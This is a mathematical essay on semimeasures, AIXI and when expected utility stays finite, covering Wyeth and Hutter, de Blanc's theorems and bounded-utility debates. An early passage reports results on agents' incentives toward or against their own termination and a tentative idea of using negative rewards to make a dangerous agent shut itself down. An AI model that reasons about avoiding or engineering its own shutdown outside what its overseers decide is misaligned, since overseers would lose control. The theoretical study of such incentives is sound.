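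Under this definition, a history that ends is worth the discounted rewards collected so far. Martin and colleagues prove that this equals the value of entering a permanent state in which every later reward is 0. The 0 is a side effect of leaving the missing terms out of the sum. Under a true probability measure, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of all policies equally, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If some histories end, the subtraction lowers their value by less, and this can change which policy is best. Suppose the discount weights add up to 1, and compare a policy that earns 0.5 at every step for ever with one that leads to certain death at once. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values are 0.5 and 0, so the agent stays alive. After subtracting 1 from every reward, they are −0.5 and 0, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that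 knows its environment always takes an available action leading to certain death if all rewards are negative, and never does if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value. They suggest tentatively that negative rewards might make a dangerous agent shut itself down, but warn that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

Learning then distorts the agent's estimate of its chance of death. Take an environment that kills the agent with probability 1/2 at every step, and an otherwise identical safe one. Each step the agent survives doubles the odds of the safe hypothesis against the dangerous one, so ten steps multiply them by 1,024. Only the agent's death could favour the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent never observes it. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, however dangerous, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to 0 along the history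 it lives through. AIXI may still believe that actions it hasn't taken would kill it. If jumping off a cliff is fatal and everything else is safe, it never jumps, so it never gathers evidence that the cliff is harmless. An agent that keeps its prior probabilities throughout, as in updateless decision theory, would not drift this way.

Whether lost probability has anything to do with death is disputed. Sterkenburg objects to reading it as the end of the universe because, if binary sequences can encode everything, they can encode that event too, and there is no reason to represent it by a missing symbol. Wyeth's informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* argues that histories tend to end after strings with short descriptions, most of which have no connection with anything destructive. It also argues that an agent could expect its hardware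 to be destroyed and still predict an endless run of blank perceptions, with no missing symbol. These objections seem strong for a prior over whole universes, which singles out no agent whose death the missing probability could represent.

### Treating the shortfall as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose an alternative in which a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions. The history continues, but the prior does not specify how, so it represents a set of probability measures rather than one. Such a set is generally called a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions, used where no single distribution can represent the uncertainty.

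The set for M, known as its core, contains every probability measure p on infinite sequences with p(A) ≥ M(A) for every event A. Informally, each member distributes the probability lost at x among the infinite continuations of x. On the toy machine, every member gives a first bit of 1 probability 3/16. The probability that a second 1 follows ranges from 1/6 to 5/6 across the core, because the missing 1/8 can go entirely to 10, entirely to 11, or be split between them. Step-by-step normalisation gives 1/2, and its measure belongs to the core. The rescaled measure mixture is outside the core because it gives a first bit of 1 a probability of only 1/14.

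To get one number out of the set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function u is

∫ M(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Here M(u ≥ b) is the extended semimeasure's value for the set of histories worth at least b. For a true measure, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For M and bounded u, it gives the lowest expected value under any measure in the core, as if an adversary took the probability lost at each string and placed it on that string's worst continuation.

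We can compare the four repairs using the earlier utility function, in which a 1 at step t is worth 2^-t. When the outcome space includes finite strings, the history "1" has utility 1/2 in the table, which is the total value accumulated before the output stops.

| Repair, on the toy machine | First bit is 1 | Second bit is 1, given a first 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled measure mixture | 1/14 | 1/2 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
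| Step-by-step normalisation | 3/16 | 1/2 | 23/96 ≈ 0.240 |
| Finite strings as outcomes | 3/16 | 1/6 (and 2/3 for no second bit) | 5/24 ≈ 0.208 |
| Worst member of the core | 3/16 | 1/6 | 5/24 ≈ 0.208 |

The last two expected utilities agree because the worst continuation of 1 is 1000…, which earns nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that, for discounted sums, the death reading and the worst-case reading give every policy the same value if there are finitely many possible rewards, all non-negative and including 0, and the discount weights have a finite sum. If rewards can be negative, the worst continuation is worse than stopping, so the two readings can give a policy different values.

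The worst-case reading has a technical advantage. If the utility function is non-negative, continuous (so that long enough beginnings almost fix the utility) and approximable from below, then its Choquet integral is approximable from below too. But the reading is pessimistic, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that pessimism doesn't follow from ignorance alone. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it and has more sympathy for Solomonoff's normalisation. One reader replied that an agent can't optimise what it can't predict, so the unpredicted part will probably be worse than the rest. That supports some pessimism, but hardly the assumption that the worst possible continuation always happens.

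### One risky choice, five answers

An example by Wyeth and Hutter shows how much depends on the interpretation. In their "perilous" environment, an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at every step, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 never ends the history, but action 2 ends it with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t = 1, 2, ... has weight 2^-t.

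Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under every interpretation, since no probability is lost. An agent that always chooses action 2 survives to collect the reward at step t with probability 2^-t. If the missing probability is interpreted as death, this policy is worth the sum of 2 × 2^-t × 2^-t over all t, which is 2/3, so always choosing action 1 is better.

On the worst-case reading, the history continues after the prediction fails and the smallest available reward is 1, so the agent is sure of at least 1 at every step. It gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^-t, which makes the value 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the risky policy is now better. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value exceeds 2/3 here because 0 is not a possible reward. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would lower the value to 2/3, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

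Step-by-step normalisation removes the danger and gives the risky policy a value of 2. Rescaling gives no answer, because the policy survives for ever with probability 0. An older definition of value in Hutter's theory counts only rewards from histories that go on for ever, without rescaling them, and gives the policy a value of 0. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, criticised this definition for a different reason: with an infinite horizon, it makes even approximately optimal behaviour impossible to compute in the limit. They replaced it with the recursive definition, which also counts rewards received before a history ends and gives the 2/3 above.

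When applied to M itself, none of the four repairs lowers the probability of any infinite sequence. So if a non-negative utility function is infinite on a computable sequence, which has positive probability under M, its expected value is still infinite after any of the repairs.

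## Which conditions keep expected utility finite

Since no repair of the prior can remove an infinite value, finiteness has to come from the utility function. Writers on the subject often ask for something to be "bounded" without specifying what. They may have any of three conditions in mind:

- **bounded utility:** every complete history has a value between −B and B, for some fixed number B;
- **bounded per-step value:** what happens at any one time step is worth at most b in absolute value;
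- **summable discount:** the weights on the time steps have a finite total S.

Bounded utility is enough by itself. Neither bounded per-step value nor a summable discount is enough alone, but the two together make utility bounded.

| Utility function | Per-step value bounded? | Discount summable? | Utility bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each good day | yes | no discount | no |
| 1 for each good day, times 2^-t | yes | yes | yes, at most 1 |
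| 4^t for a good day at step t, times 2^-t | no | yes | no |
| Gliders within reach at step t, times 2^-t | no | yes | yes, at most 34 |
| 1 if anybody ever presses the button | not a sum over steps | no discount | yes, at most 1 |

### Bounded utility under any probability measure

Suppose a utility function U always lies between −B and B. For its expected utility to be defined, U must also be measurable, which means that for every number c, the set of histories worth more than c has a probability. Any limit of functions that each depend only on a finite beginning of the history is measurable. This covers discounted sums and the button example, which is the limit of "somebody presses the button within the first n steps".

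Divide the range from −B to B into N slices of equal width, and let pᵢ be the probability that a history's utility falls into slice i. If we replace each history's utility by the lower end aᵢ of its slice, the expected value becomes an ordinary finite sum, p₁a₁ + … + p_N a_N. The probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so this sum is a weighted average of numbers between −B and B and must itself lie in that range. Using the upper ends of the slices instead raises it by 2B/N. As N grows, the two sums converge to the same number, which is the expected value. Therefore

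|E[U]| ≤ B.

The proof uses only the basic properties of a probability measure. The prior may give half its weight to 000…, or 99% to sequences that repeat every ten steps. It may even give all its weight to one sequence, in which case the expected utility is the utility of that sequence. Extra weight on repeating or recurring patterns can change the expected utility, but it always stays between −B and B.

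The bound also holds for each way of handling M's lost probability. Rescaling and step-by-step normalisation both produce probability measures, so the proof applies. If finite strings count as outcomes, the bound requires their utilities to lie between −B and B too. The worst-case reading takes the lowest expected value over a set of probability measures, and the bound holds for each of them. Wyeth and Hutter note that their integral is always finite for bounded utility but can be infinite if utility is only required to be non-negative.

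Some measures also give finite expected values to unbounded utility functions. Suppose a history's utility is the number of 0s before its first 1, or 0 if it contains no 1. Under fair coin flips, the expected utility is 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + … = 1. Under M, it is infinite. The probability that a history starts with n zeros followed by a 1 is at least a constant times 2^-K(n), and so at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²). Multiplying by the utility n gives at least a constant times 1/(log n)², and the sum of these terms diverges. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved for a related model that a computable utility function has convergent expected values only if it is bounded.

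### Bounded steps and a summable discount

Let vₜ be the value at step t and dₜ its discount weight, where |vₜ| ≤ b and the non-negative weights sum to S. Then

|U| ≤ Σ dₜ|vₜ| ≤ b Σ dₜ = bS,

so utility is bounded with B = bS, and the previous proof applies. For an exponential discount that starts at γ^0, the limit is b/(1 − γ). If it starts at γ^1, the limit is bγ/(1 − γ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.95, these are 20 and 19.

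Leike makes two separate assumptions, that the discount is summable and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and warns that the discounted sum may diverge if rewards are unbounded. The choice of interval matters little because shifting and rescaling bounded rewards to fit it doesn't change which policies are best, unless histories can end.

The same inequality limits the error from using only the beginning of a history. Ignoring every step from m onwards changes the utility by at most b times the total weight of those steps, which is bγ^m/(1 − γ) for an exponential discount starting at γ^0. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first 100 steps determine the utility to within 0.0003. If the probabilities of all beginnings of length 100 are known, a finite sum over them therefore approximates the expected utility.

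Nothing in the argument requires the discount to be exponential. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, allows any positive, non-increasing discount sequence with a finite total. The weights 1/t² qualify. For t ≥ 2, 1/t² is less than 1/(t − 1) − 1/t, and when we add up these differences everything cancels except the initial 1. The total of all the weights, including the first, is therefore at most 2. (Its exact value is π²/6, about 1.64.)

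The weights 1/t also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the next eight, and so on. The sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 14.4 after a million terms. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) includes a finite total in its definition of a discount sequence. It requires decay faster than exponential only to extend its results about learning agents.

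### Finite utility without discounting

A bounded utility function does not have to discount the future. In the button example, a press has the same value on the first day as a billion years later. Squark's function 1 − e^(−T/τ) depends on the number of years lived and would not change if the same years came later.

Legg and Hutter distinguish two roles of discounting, keeping the sum of rewards finite and expressing a preference about when rewards arrive. They wanted a measure of intelligence without an adjustable discount factor, so they dropped the discount and required that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1. An environment may give rewards of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, or nothing for a thousand steps and then 1, but it can't give 1 at every step. They acknowledge that this further restricts the class of environments. The method is less natural for a utility function over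 whole universes, because the universal prior includes the universe of endless good days regardless of how we value it, so the utility function itself would have to limit that universe's value.

The long-run proportion of good days is another bounded utility without a discount, but the proportion may never settle. Hutter gives the example of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, where the proportion of 1s keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. A short program prints this sequence, so M gives it positive probability and we can't ignore it. One solution is to use the lower limit of the proportion, here 1/3, which exists for every history and lies between 0 and 1. The resulting utility has a finite expected value under every prior, but it gives no weight to anything that happens in a finite stretch of time.

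### When values grow over time

Exponential discounting may not keep the total finite if per-step values grow. Suppose the value at step t is c^t, with c greater than 1. Its discounted value is (γc)^t, and the sum from t = 0 is 1/(1 − γc) if γ is below 1/c and infinite otherwise. At γ = 1/c, growth exactly cancels the discount, so every step contributes 1. If values grow by 3% per step, for instance, γ = 0.95 gives a total of about 46.5, while γ = 0.98 gives an infinite one.

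Economists use the same condition in models of saving. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) takes the condition α^θ β < 1 from earlier work by Alvarez and Stokey. Here β is the discount factor, α is the largest factor by which wealth can grow in one period, and θ describes how reward rises with wealth. If wealth can grow by at most 5% per period and reward is proportional to its square root, then θ = 1/2 and β must be below about 0.976. If reward is proportional to wealth, β must be below about 0.952.

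The paper extends the condition to discount factors and growth rates that vary at random. For some number of steps n, the expected product of the discount and growth factors over n steps must be below 1 by a fixed margin from every starting state. Averaging over starting states is not enough. Suppose a fair coin flip at the start permanently sets the combined factor to either 0.8 or 1.01. The average factor is 0.905, but the 1.01 branch has probability 1/2 and contributes an infinite amount to the expected utility. A universal prior is a mixture of many such permanent alternatives, so a low average growth rate across its hypotheses does not guarantee that expected utility is finite.

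More generally, if |vₜ| ≤ g(t) in every history and the products dₜg(t) have a finite sum, this sum bounds utility. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) describes a similar method for unbounded rewards, which divides an agent's value function by a positive function chosen to grow along with it. When g(t) = c^t, dividing the values at step t by c^t makes them bounded, and the discount becomes (γc)^t.

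Any exponential discount with γ below 1 gives a finite total when values grow like a power of t, however high the power. With the discount 1/t², the total for values that grow like t^p is finite only if p is below 1.

### Expected utility on the toy machine

The toy machine illustrates these differences numerically. As in the comparison of the four repairs, a 1 at step t is worth 2^-t, so no history is worth more than 1. If finite histories count as outcomes, the expected utility of 5/24 breaks down as follows.

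| History | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000… | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101… | 1/4 | 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 1, then nothing | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Copied coin flips | 1/8 | 1/2 on average | 1/16 |

Rescaling removes the history that stops. The other two contributions add up to 1/12 + 1/16 = 7/48, and dividing by the remaining weight of 7/8 gives 1/6. Step-by-step normalisation instead moves the stopping history's weight of 1/8 to histories that start with 1 and continue with fair coin flips. These are worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on average, so the third contribution rises from 1/16 to 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32 and the total becomes 23/96.

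Without the weights 2^-t, each 1 adds 1 to the utility, and the expected utility is infinite under all these treatments. If we count finite histories, the first T steps contribute 3T/16 + 1/8 to the expected utility when T is even, or about 188 for T = 1,000.

The weights 1/t² give a finite expected utility of about 0.33. With weights 1/t, the first million steps contribute only about 2.7, but the expected utility is infinite. Someone who simulated the machine for a million steps could easily conclude, wrongly, that the sum converges.

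Expected utility can stay finite even when values grow over time. If a 1 at step t is worth 1.5^t before applying the weight 2^-t, its discounted value is 0.75^t, and the expected utility is about 0.60. If it is worth 2^t, the growth exactly cancels the weights, and the sum is infinite, as it is without discounting.

### The glider maximiser

Squark's glider maximiser has per-step values that grow without limit, yet its utility is bounded. There cannot be more gliders than cells, so the (2t + 1)² cells within the agent's reach at step t are a generous limit on their number. With γ = 1/2, the discounted limits are

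1 + 9/2 + 25/4 + 49/8 + 81/16 + … = 34.

To check the total, expand (2t + 1)² as 4t² + 4t + 1. The sums of t²/2^t, t/2^t and 1/2^t from t = 0 are 6, 2 and 2, and 4 × 6 + 4 × 2 + 2 = 34. The discounted terms rise until t = 2, because the region initially grows faster than the discount shrinks, and fall from then on. For any γ below 1, the same calculation gives

(1 + 6γ + γ²)/(1 − γ)³.

This is 7,210 for γ = 0.9 and about 7.9 million for γ = 0.99. A patient glider maximiser can have very large utilities, but they are still bounded. With the discount 1/t² they would be unbounded, since each term (2t + 1)²/t² is greater than 4 and the sum diverges.

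When the agent in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers other universes, its utility function subtracts a penalty for decoded cells that break the rules of the game. If the penalty is k per cell with the same discount, and γ = 1/2, utility lies between −34k and 34. These limits hold even in lawless universes, because the function depends only on cells in a fixed region. If it counted gliders anywhere in the universe, the speed of influence in the Game of Life would no longer limit the count, and some programs would print universes with infinitely many gliders at a single step.

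Squark explained that the discount factor makes the agent care less about later times, but still care about all of them. The reader who asked about it had guessed that it might be a cut-off, so that the agent would care about only finitely many steps. A cut-off would also make the sum finite, but the reader disliked the idea of an agent that stops caring after some fixed time, however distant.

### A dispute about discounting and convergence

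Commenters on LessWrong debated whether exponential discounting can keep expected utility finite when utility is unbounded. In *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, PhilGoetz held that exponential discounting and no discounting are the only consistent options. The commenter endoself objected that expected utilities fail to converge even with discounting, and cited de Blanc. PhilGoetz replied that de Blanc's result could be read as an argument for discounting, because the result no longer holds once discounting is applied.

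PhilGoetz reasoned that utility can be unbounded and still stay below c^t from some time onwards, for some number c. Exponential discounting with a discount factor γ below 1/c then makes the sum over time converge. PhilGoetz expected any realistic sequence of utilities to satisfy this growth condition.

One reply was that the growth occurs across hypotheses, not over time, so only an uncomputable weighting could offset it. Another commenter explained that in the model behind the result, the agent sends the environment one number and receives one number back, and utility depends only on that response. Expected utility already diverges for this single response, and there is no future to discount. Multiplying the utility by a discount factor γ would shrink every term of the sum by the same factor, so the sum would still diverge.

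PhilGoetz turned out to have been analysing a different paper. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) assigns utility to an infinite sequence of perceptions, so time does play a part. But its theorem concerns the utility of the whole sequence, which already includes any discount. If one number c works for all histories from the first step on, then with γ below 1/c the discounted utility is bounded and the theorem does not apply to it. PhilGoetz was therefore right that discounting can produce convergence under this condition, but this is not a counterexample to de Blanc's theorem, because discounting replaces an unbounded utility function with a bounded one.

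Expected utility can be infinite if each history only has to stay below c^t eventually, from a time that depends on the history. Suppose the first 1 in a history is worth 2^(t²) if it comes at step t, and nothing else has any value. Every history then contains at most one valuable step, so its discounted utility is finite. But a program for the history whose only 1 is at step t needs little more than K(t) bits. This history therefore contributes at least a constant times γ^t 2^(t²)/(t (log t)²) to the expected utility, and this tends to infinity as t grows, for every positive γ. The expected utility is infinite even though each history has a finite value, because the values grow across histories faster than any exponential discount shrinks them.

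A computable weighting can also keep the total finite when histories arrive one bit at a time, so the claim that only an uncomputable weighting would help is too strong in that case. There are 2^t possible beginnings of length t. If vₜ is a computable function of the first t bits, a program can check every beginning and find the largest absolute value of vₜ, g(t). The computable weights 2^-t/(1 + g(t)) then keep the total below 1. This doesn't work if a single perception can be any whole number, as in the model with one response, because there may then be no largest value even at the first step.

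The commenter who explained that model also suggested a compromise, which is to limit the value of whatever happens in any bounded region of space and time, and then let the region grow. Exponential discounting might then be enough, or even 1/t², though probably not 1/t. The commenter thought that working out the details would take a lot of work. If the limit is the same at every time step, the inequality |U| ≤ bS is enough. If the limit rises with the size of the region, as it does for the glider maximiser, the discount factor must also shrink faster than the limit grows.

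PhilGoetz further objected that even a utility between −1 and 1 can diverge when summed. This is true of per-step values, but a utility function on whole histories doesn't need to be summed over time. The thread also considered whether an agent could make do with an expected utility like 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose partial sums always stay between 0 and 1. One commenter pointed out that these bounds depend on the order of the terms. Rearranged as 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − …, the same terms have partial sums between 0 and 2, and in other arrangements the partial sums grow without limit. The terms of an expected utility belong to different hypotheses, which have no natural order, unlike steps in time. With bounded utility the order makes no difference, because the absolute values of the terms add up to at most B.

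## Why unbounded utility has no expected value under a universal prior

If utility has no upper limit, it can grow much faster from one history to the next than probability shrinks, because a short program can compute an enormous number. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s with that many levels. A program that computes m↑↑↑m and then prints a history worth that much needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log m + 2 log log m bits for m. Going from m = 3 to m = 4 hardly changes the program's weight, but it raises the utility enormously, from 3↑↑↑3 to 4↑↑↑4.

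For M, dominance gives a short proof of this intuition. Suppose a utility function is computable, never negative and unbounded. For each n, an algorithm can find a finite beginning that guarantees a utility of at least 2^n. A lottery can then pick n with probability 2^-n and continue the n-th beginning with 0s forever. Its expected utility is at least 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + … = 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The lottery is a computable measure, so by dominance the expected utility under M is infinite too. This lottery is a version of the St. Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the first tails. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sketches this construction.

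De Blanc's theorems cover many more priors. In one example, the i-th program has weight 2^-i. A program of 20 bits comes after more than a million shorter ones, so its weight is below 2^-1,000,000 instead of 2^-20. With these weights, utilities that only double no longer produce an infinite sum, and the proof requires utilities that grow faster than every computable function.

### One question and one answer

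The 2007 theorem concerns the model in which the agent sends one number and values only the number it gets back. The environment is thus a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, and the agent has already tested finitely many inputs. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- every computable function that fits the results so far has positive probability;
- a computable rule assigns a positive number to every program, and if the program computes one of these functions, the function's probability is at least that number;
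- the absolute value of utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

The probabilities need not be computable, and uncomputable environments may also have positive probability. For any untested input k, the proof has four steps.

1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs 0 to x returns on input k, ignoring those that never answer. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which record how much the programs of a given size can achieve before they halt.
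2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it did not, adding a constant to some computable function would give a computable F with F(x) > B(x) for every x. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so some program p returns F(p) on every input. But then B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
3. Turn each program n into an environment G(n). On tested inputs, G(n) returns the known results. On any other input, it runs program n on k, obtains a number b, and searches for a response whose utility is at least b in absolute value. If program n answers, the search succeeds, because utility is unbounded. G only rewrites the text of a program, so it is computable even though no algorithm can tell which programs will answer.
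4. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/(lower bound on the probability of G(y)) for y up to x, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(x) ≥ q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, take the program u that returned B(x). The environment G(u) has probability at least 1/q(x), and its response is worth at least B(x) in absolute value. Its term in the expected utility therefore has size at least 1.

Since B grows without limit, these terms come from infinitely many environments. A series with infinitely many terms of size at least 1 cannot converge, so no untested input has an expected utility.

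### An endless run of perceptions

De Blanc's 2009 theorem requires a utility function that depends on the whole sequence of perceptions and is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that some algorithm takes a finite beginning of a sequence and returns a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and that these lower bounds have no upper limit. The algorithm may return nothing for some beginnings. The undiscounted number of good days meets the condition, because the number of good days so far is a lower bound on the total. An exponential discount makes the total bounded, so the condition fails.

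The environments in the proof first reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far. They then compute an enormous number, find a sequence of perceptions whose utility is at least that number, and give it to the agent one perception at a time. To find the sequence, they run the algorithm on all finite beginnings in parallel, because it might run forever on the first one they try.

These environments ignore the agent's actions, so the same huge terms appear in the expected utility of every policy. Learning doesn't remove these terms, because the environments fit all past perceptions perfectly and so, by Bayes' rule, the evidence never lowers their probabilities. Every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined, and it is always undefined if utility is also computably unbounded from below.

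### A counterexample with too few hypotheses

One LessWrong contributor found the 2007 proof hard to follow and looked for a counterexample. They set utility equal to the number received and considered hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃, ..., where fᵢ has probability 3/4^i and never returns more than 2^i. These probabilities add up to 1. Utility is unbounded, but expected utility is at most the sum of 3 × 2^i/4^i, which is 3.

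The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem doesn't allow a free choice of hypotheses. It requires every computable function that agrees with the finitely many results so far to have positive probability. One commenter pointed out that the list omits a function that matches f₄ on all tested inputs and does something quite different on every other input. The contributor conceded this, and remarked that the theorem gives weight to hypotheses whose only support is that nobody has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day but one.

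Another commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell, because it requires computing a lower bound on a hypothesis's probability without knowing whether its program ever halts. Some priors don't meet this requirement. For example, a prior could divide each hypothesis's weight by 1 plus the size of its payoff, which would make the expected utility of a given input finite. Computing that weight requires running the program, which may never finish. The universal prior does meet the requirement, because the weight 2^-length depends only on the program's text.

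### Do the exits lead anywhere?

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the result: utility could depend on something other than perceptions, the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, utility could be uncomputable, or it could be bounded.

Changing what utility depends on does little by itself to prevent divergence. The short proof for M also works if the sequence represents a universe, provided that finite beginnings can guarantee arbitrarily high utility. Kaarel Hänni's unfinished note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* makes a similar argument for an agent that values happy lives rather than its own perceptions. Hänni's program contains all the agent's past observations. It computes m↑↑↑m in a workspace, then simulates one long happy life that many times. If everything except m takes C bits, the program's weight is roughly 2^-C/m, and the sum of (m↑↑↑m)/m diverges. Encoding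 m so that the program is self-delimiting divides the weight by a further factor of about (log m)², but the sum still diverges.

Hänni assumes at first that utility is proportional to the number of lives, even identical ones, and that computation in the workspace doesn't count as part of the universe. The first assumption is unnecessary if some universes have provably large utility, because the program can search for one and then run it. Hänni notes that a search that simulates candidate universes might create suffering, so the program would need to prove a universe's value without running it.

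Considering fewer hypotheses works, as the failed counterexample shows, but the agent must then give probability zero to computable worlds that its evidence doesn't exclude. A milder version, the "leverage penalty", makes hypotheses less probable the more is at stake in them. In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, one participant objects that if a single decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, 3↑↑↑3 people might also face correlated ordinary decisions, with just as much at stake. Hänni considers deriving the penalty from the improbability of being the one person with so much influence, but this wouldn't penalise worlds full of beings who matter morally but never act. A penalty tied directly to utility avoids both problems, but the agent would then disbelieve in a world merely because it would be very good or very bad.

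As an example of uncomputable utility, de Blanc suggests setting a sequence's utility equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, and states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. The theorem doesn't apply because no algorithm can find a sequence of complexity above m for every m. Such an algorithm would describe that sequence in about log m + 2 log log m bits plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large. Under the prior 2^-i, the expected utility is also finite for any computable policy. The policy and the number i together determine the perceptions, so the complexity of the perceptions is at most log i + 2 log log i plus a constant, and the factor 2^-i makes the sum converge.

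With weights of 2^-length, the claim is false. Let sₙ be the sequence of n ones followed by zeros for ever. Its complexity equals K(n) up to a constant, and its probability is at least a constant times 2^-K(n), hence at least c/(n (log n)²) for some c > 0. There are 2^k numbers n from 2^k up to 2^(k+1). Fewer than 2^(k−1) programs are shorter than k − 1 bits, so at least half of these numbers have K(n) ≥ k − 1. Apart from the constant difference in complexity, which is negligible for large k, together they contribute at least

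2^(k−1) × (k − 1) × c/(2^(k+1) (k + 1)²) = c(k − 1)/(4(k + 1)²),

or about c/(4k). The sum of 1/k over all k diverges, so the expected complexity is infinite. Under M the failure is even more direct, because M gives positive weight to fair coin flips, which almost surely produce a sequence that no program prints and whose complexity is therefore infinite.

Some other uncomputable utilities have finite expectations. Suppose the number n has probability 2^-K(n), with any remaining probability on an outcome with utility 0. Let r(n) be the total probability of all numbers from n upwards, and let the utility of n be 1/√r(n). This utility is unbounded, but each term 2^-K(n)/√r(n) is at most 2(√r(n) − √r(n+1)), so the expected utility is at most 2. However, the utility grows extremely slowly, so it is little help to someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. If some 40-bit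 program prints 3↑↑↑3, then no number up to 3↑↑↑3 has utility above 2^20, or about a million.

### The price of a bound

That leaves bounded utility, which guarantees a finite expectation under any prior. The main objection is that it makes an agent almost indifferent between very large goods. Squark's function, for example, gives a life of T years a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ). If τ is 1,000 years, a life of 10,000 years is worth about 0.99995, and no finite life is worth more than 1. The agent therefore prefers a 50% chance of 10,000 years to a 49.99% chance of any longer finite life, even one of 3↑↑↑3 years. In *Trust in Bayes*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a similar comparison to argue that a bound introduced to avoid paradoxes is "the wrong morality".

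Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, presents an argument by Vann McGee in terms of numbers of lives. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is already very close to the upper bound, and a fair coin determines how many people there will be. If it lands heads, there is one happy person. If it lands tails, 100n people are born, but all except n of them die painlessly as babies. We can either give the one person an extra chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or save the other 99n people if it lands tails. If n is large enough, an agent with bounded utility chooses the chocolate bar. Goodsell considers this ridiculous, since the two benefits are equally probable and one is trivial.

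A higher bound postpones this problem but makes the agent more sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the best possible history is worth 10^12 times as much as some ordinary benefit, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of nearly reaching it is worth about ten such benefits. Under a universal prior, making a hypothesis's program 30 bits longer divides its weight by only about a billion. The expected utility is finite, but strange hypotheses may still determine most of it. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post, however, expected an agent with large but bounded utilities to behave fairly normally, keeping its options open and trying to find out what is going on, because that is a good way to raise the probability of a very good outcome.

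Replacing a non-negative utility function f with f/(1 + f), which is always below 1, preserves the ranking of sure outcomes but can change the ranking of gambles. Some commenters on LessWrong have argued from the unchanged ranking of outcomes that bounding utility changes nothing important. But utilities in decision theory represent preferences between gambles, and only shifting them or multiplying them by a positive number preserves those preferences. For example, compare a sure outcome with f = 1 and a fair coin flip between f = 3 and f = 0. Under f, the gamble is better, by 1.5 to 1. Under f/(1 + f), the sure outcome is worth 1/2 and the gamble only 3/8. A 50% chance of a prize, with f = 0 otherwise, is now always worth less than the sure outcome, however large the prize.

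Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an agent, Methuselah, whose preferences no bounded utility function can represent. For every positive probability p, there is a finite n such that Methuselah would give up a dollar for a chance p of living n more years. They see nothing incoherent in this. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, also find most arguments for bounded utility weak, and distrust intuitions about huge stakes. They mention an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

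### McGee's bets

McGee also argued for bounded utility with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. The bets are on a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands tails. The amounts in the table are in units of utility, and each bet is void in all cases not listed.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3/2 |
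| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The bets continue in the same way, and their expected gains add up to 2. But an agent that accepts them all always loses 1. If the first tails is on toss 3, for example, it gains 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4. After the first N bets, the agent has lost 1 unless the first N − 1 tosses were all heads. The expected gain comes from the prize in this case, which grows as the case becomes less likely. If the utility of the agent's total winnings is bounded, the prize eventually stops compensating for the loss, and the agent refuses a long enough package of bets.

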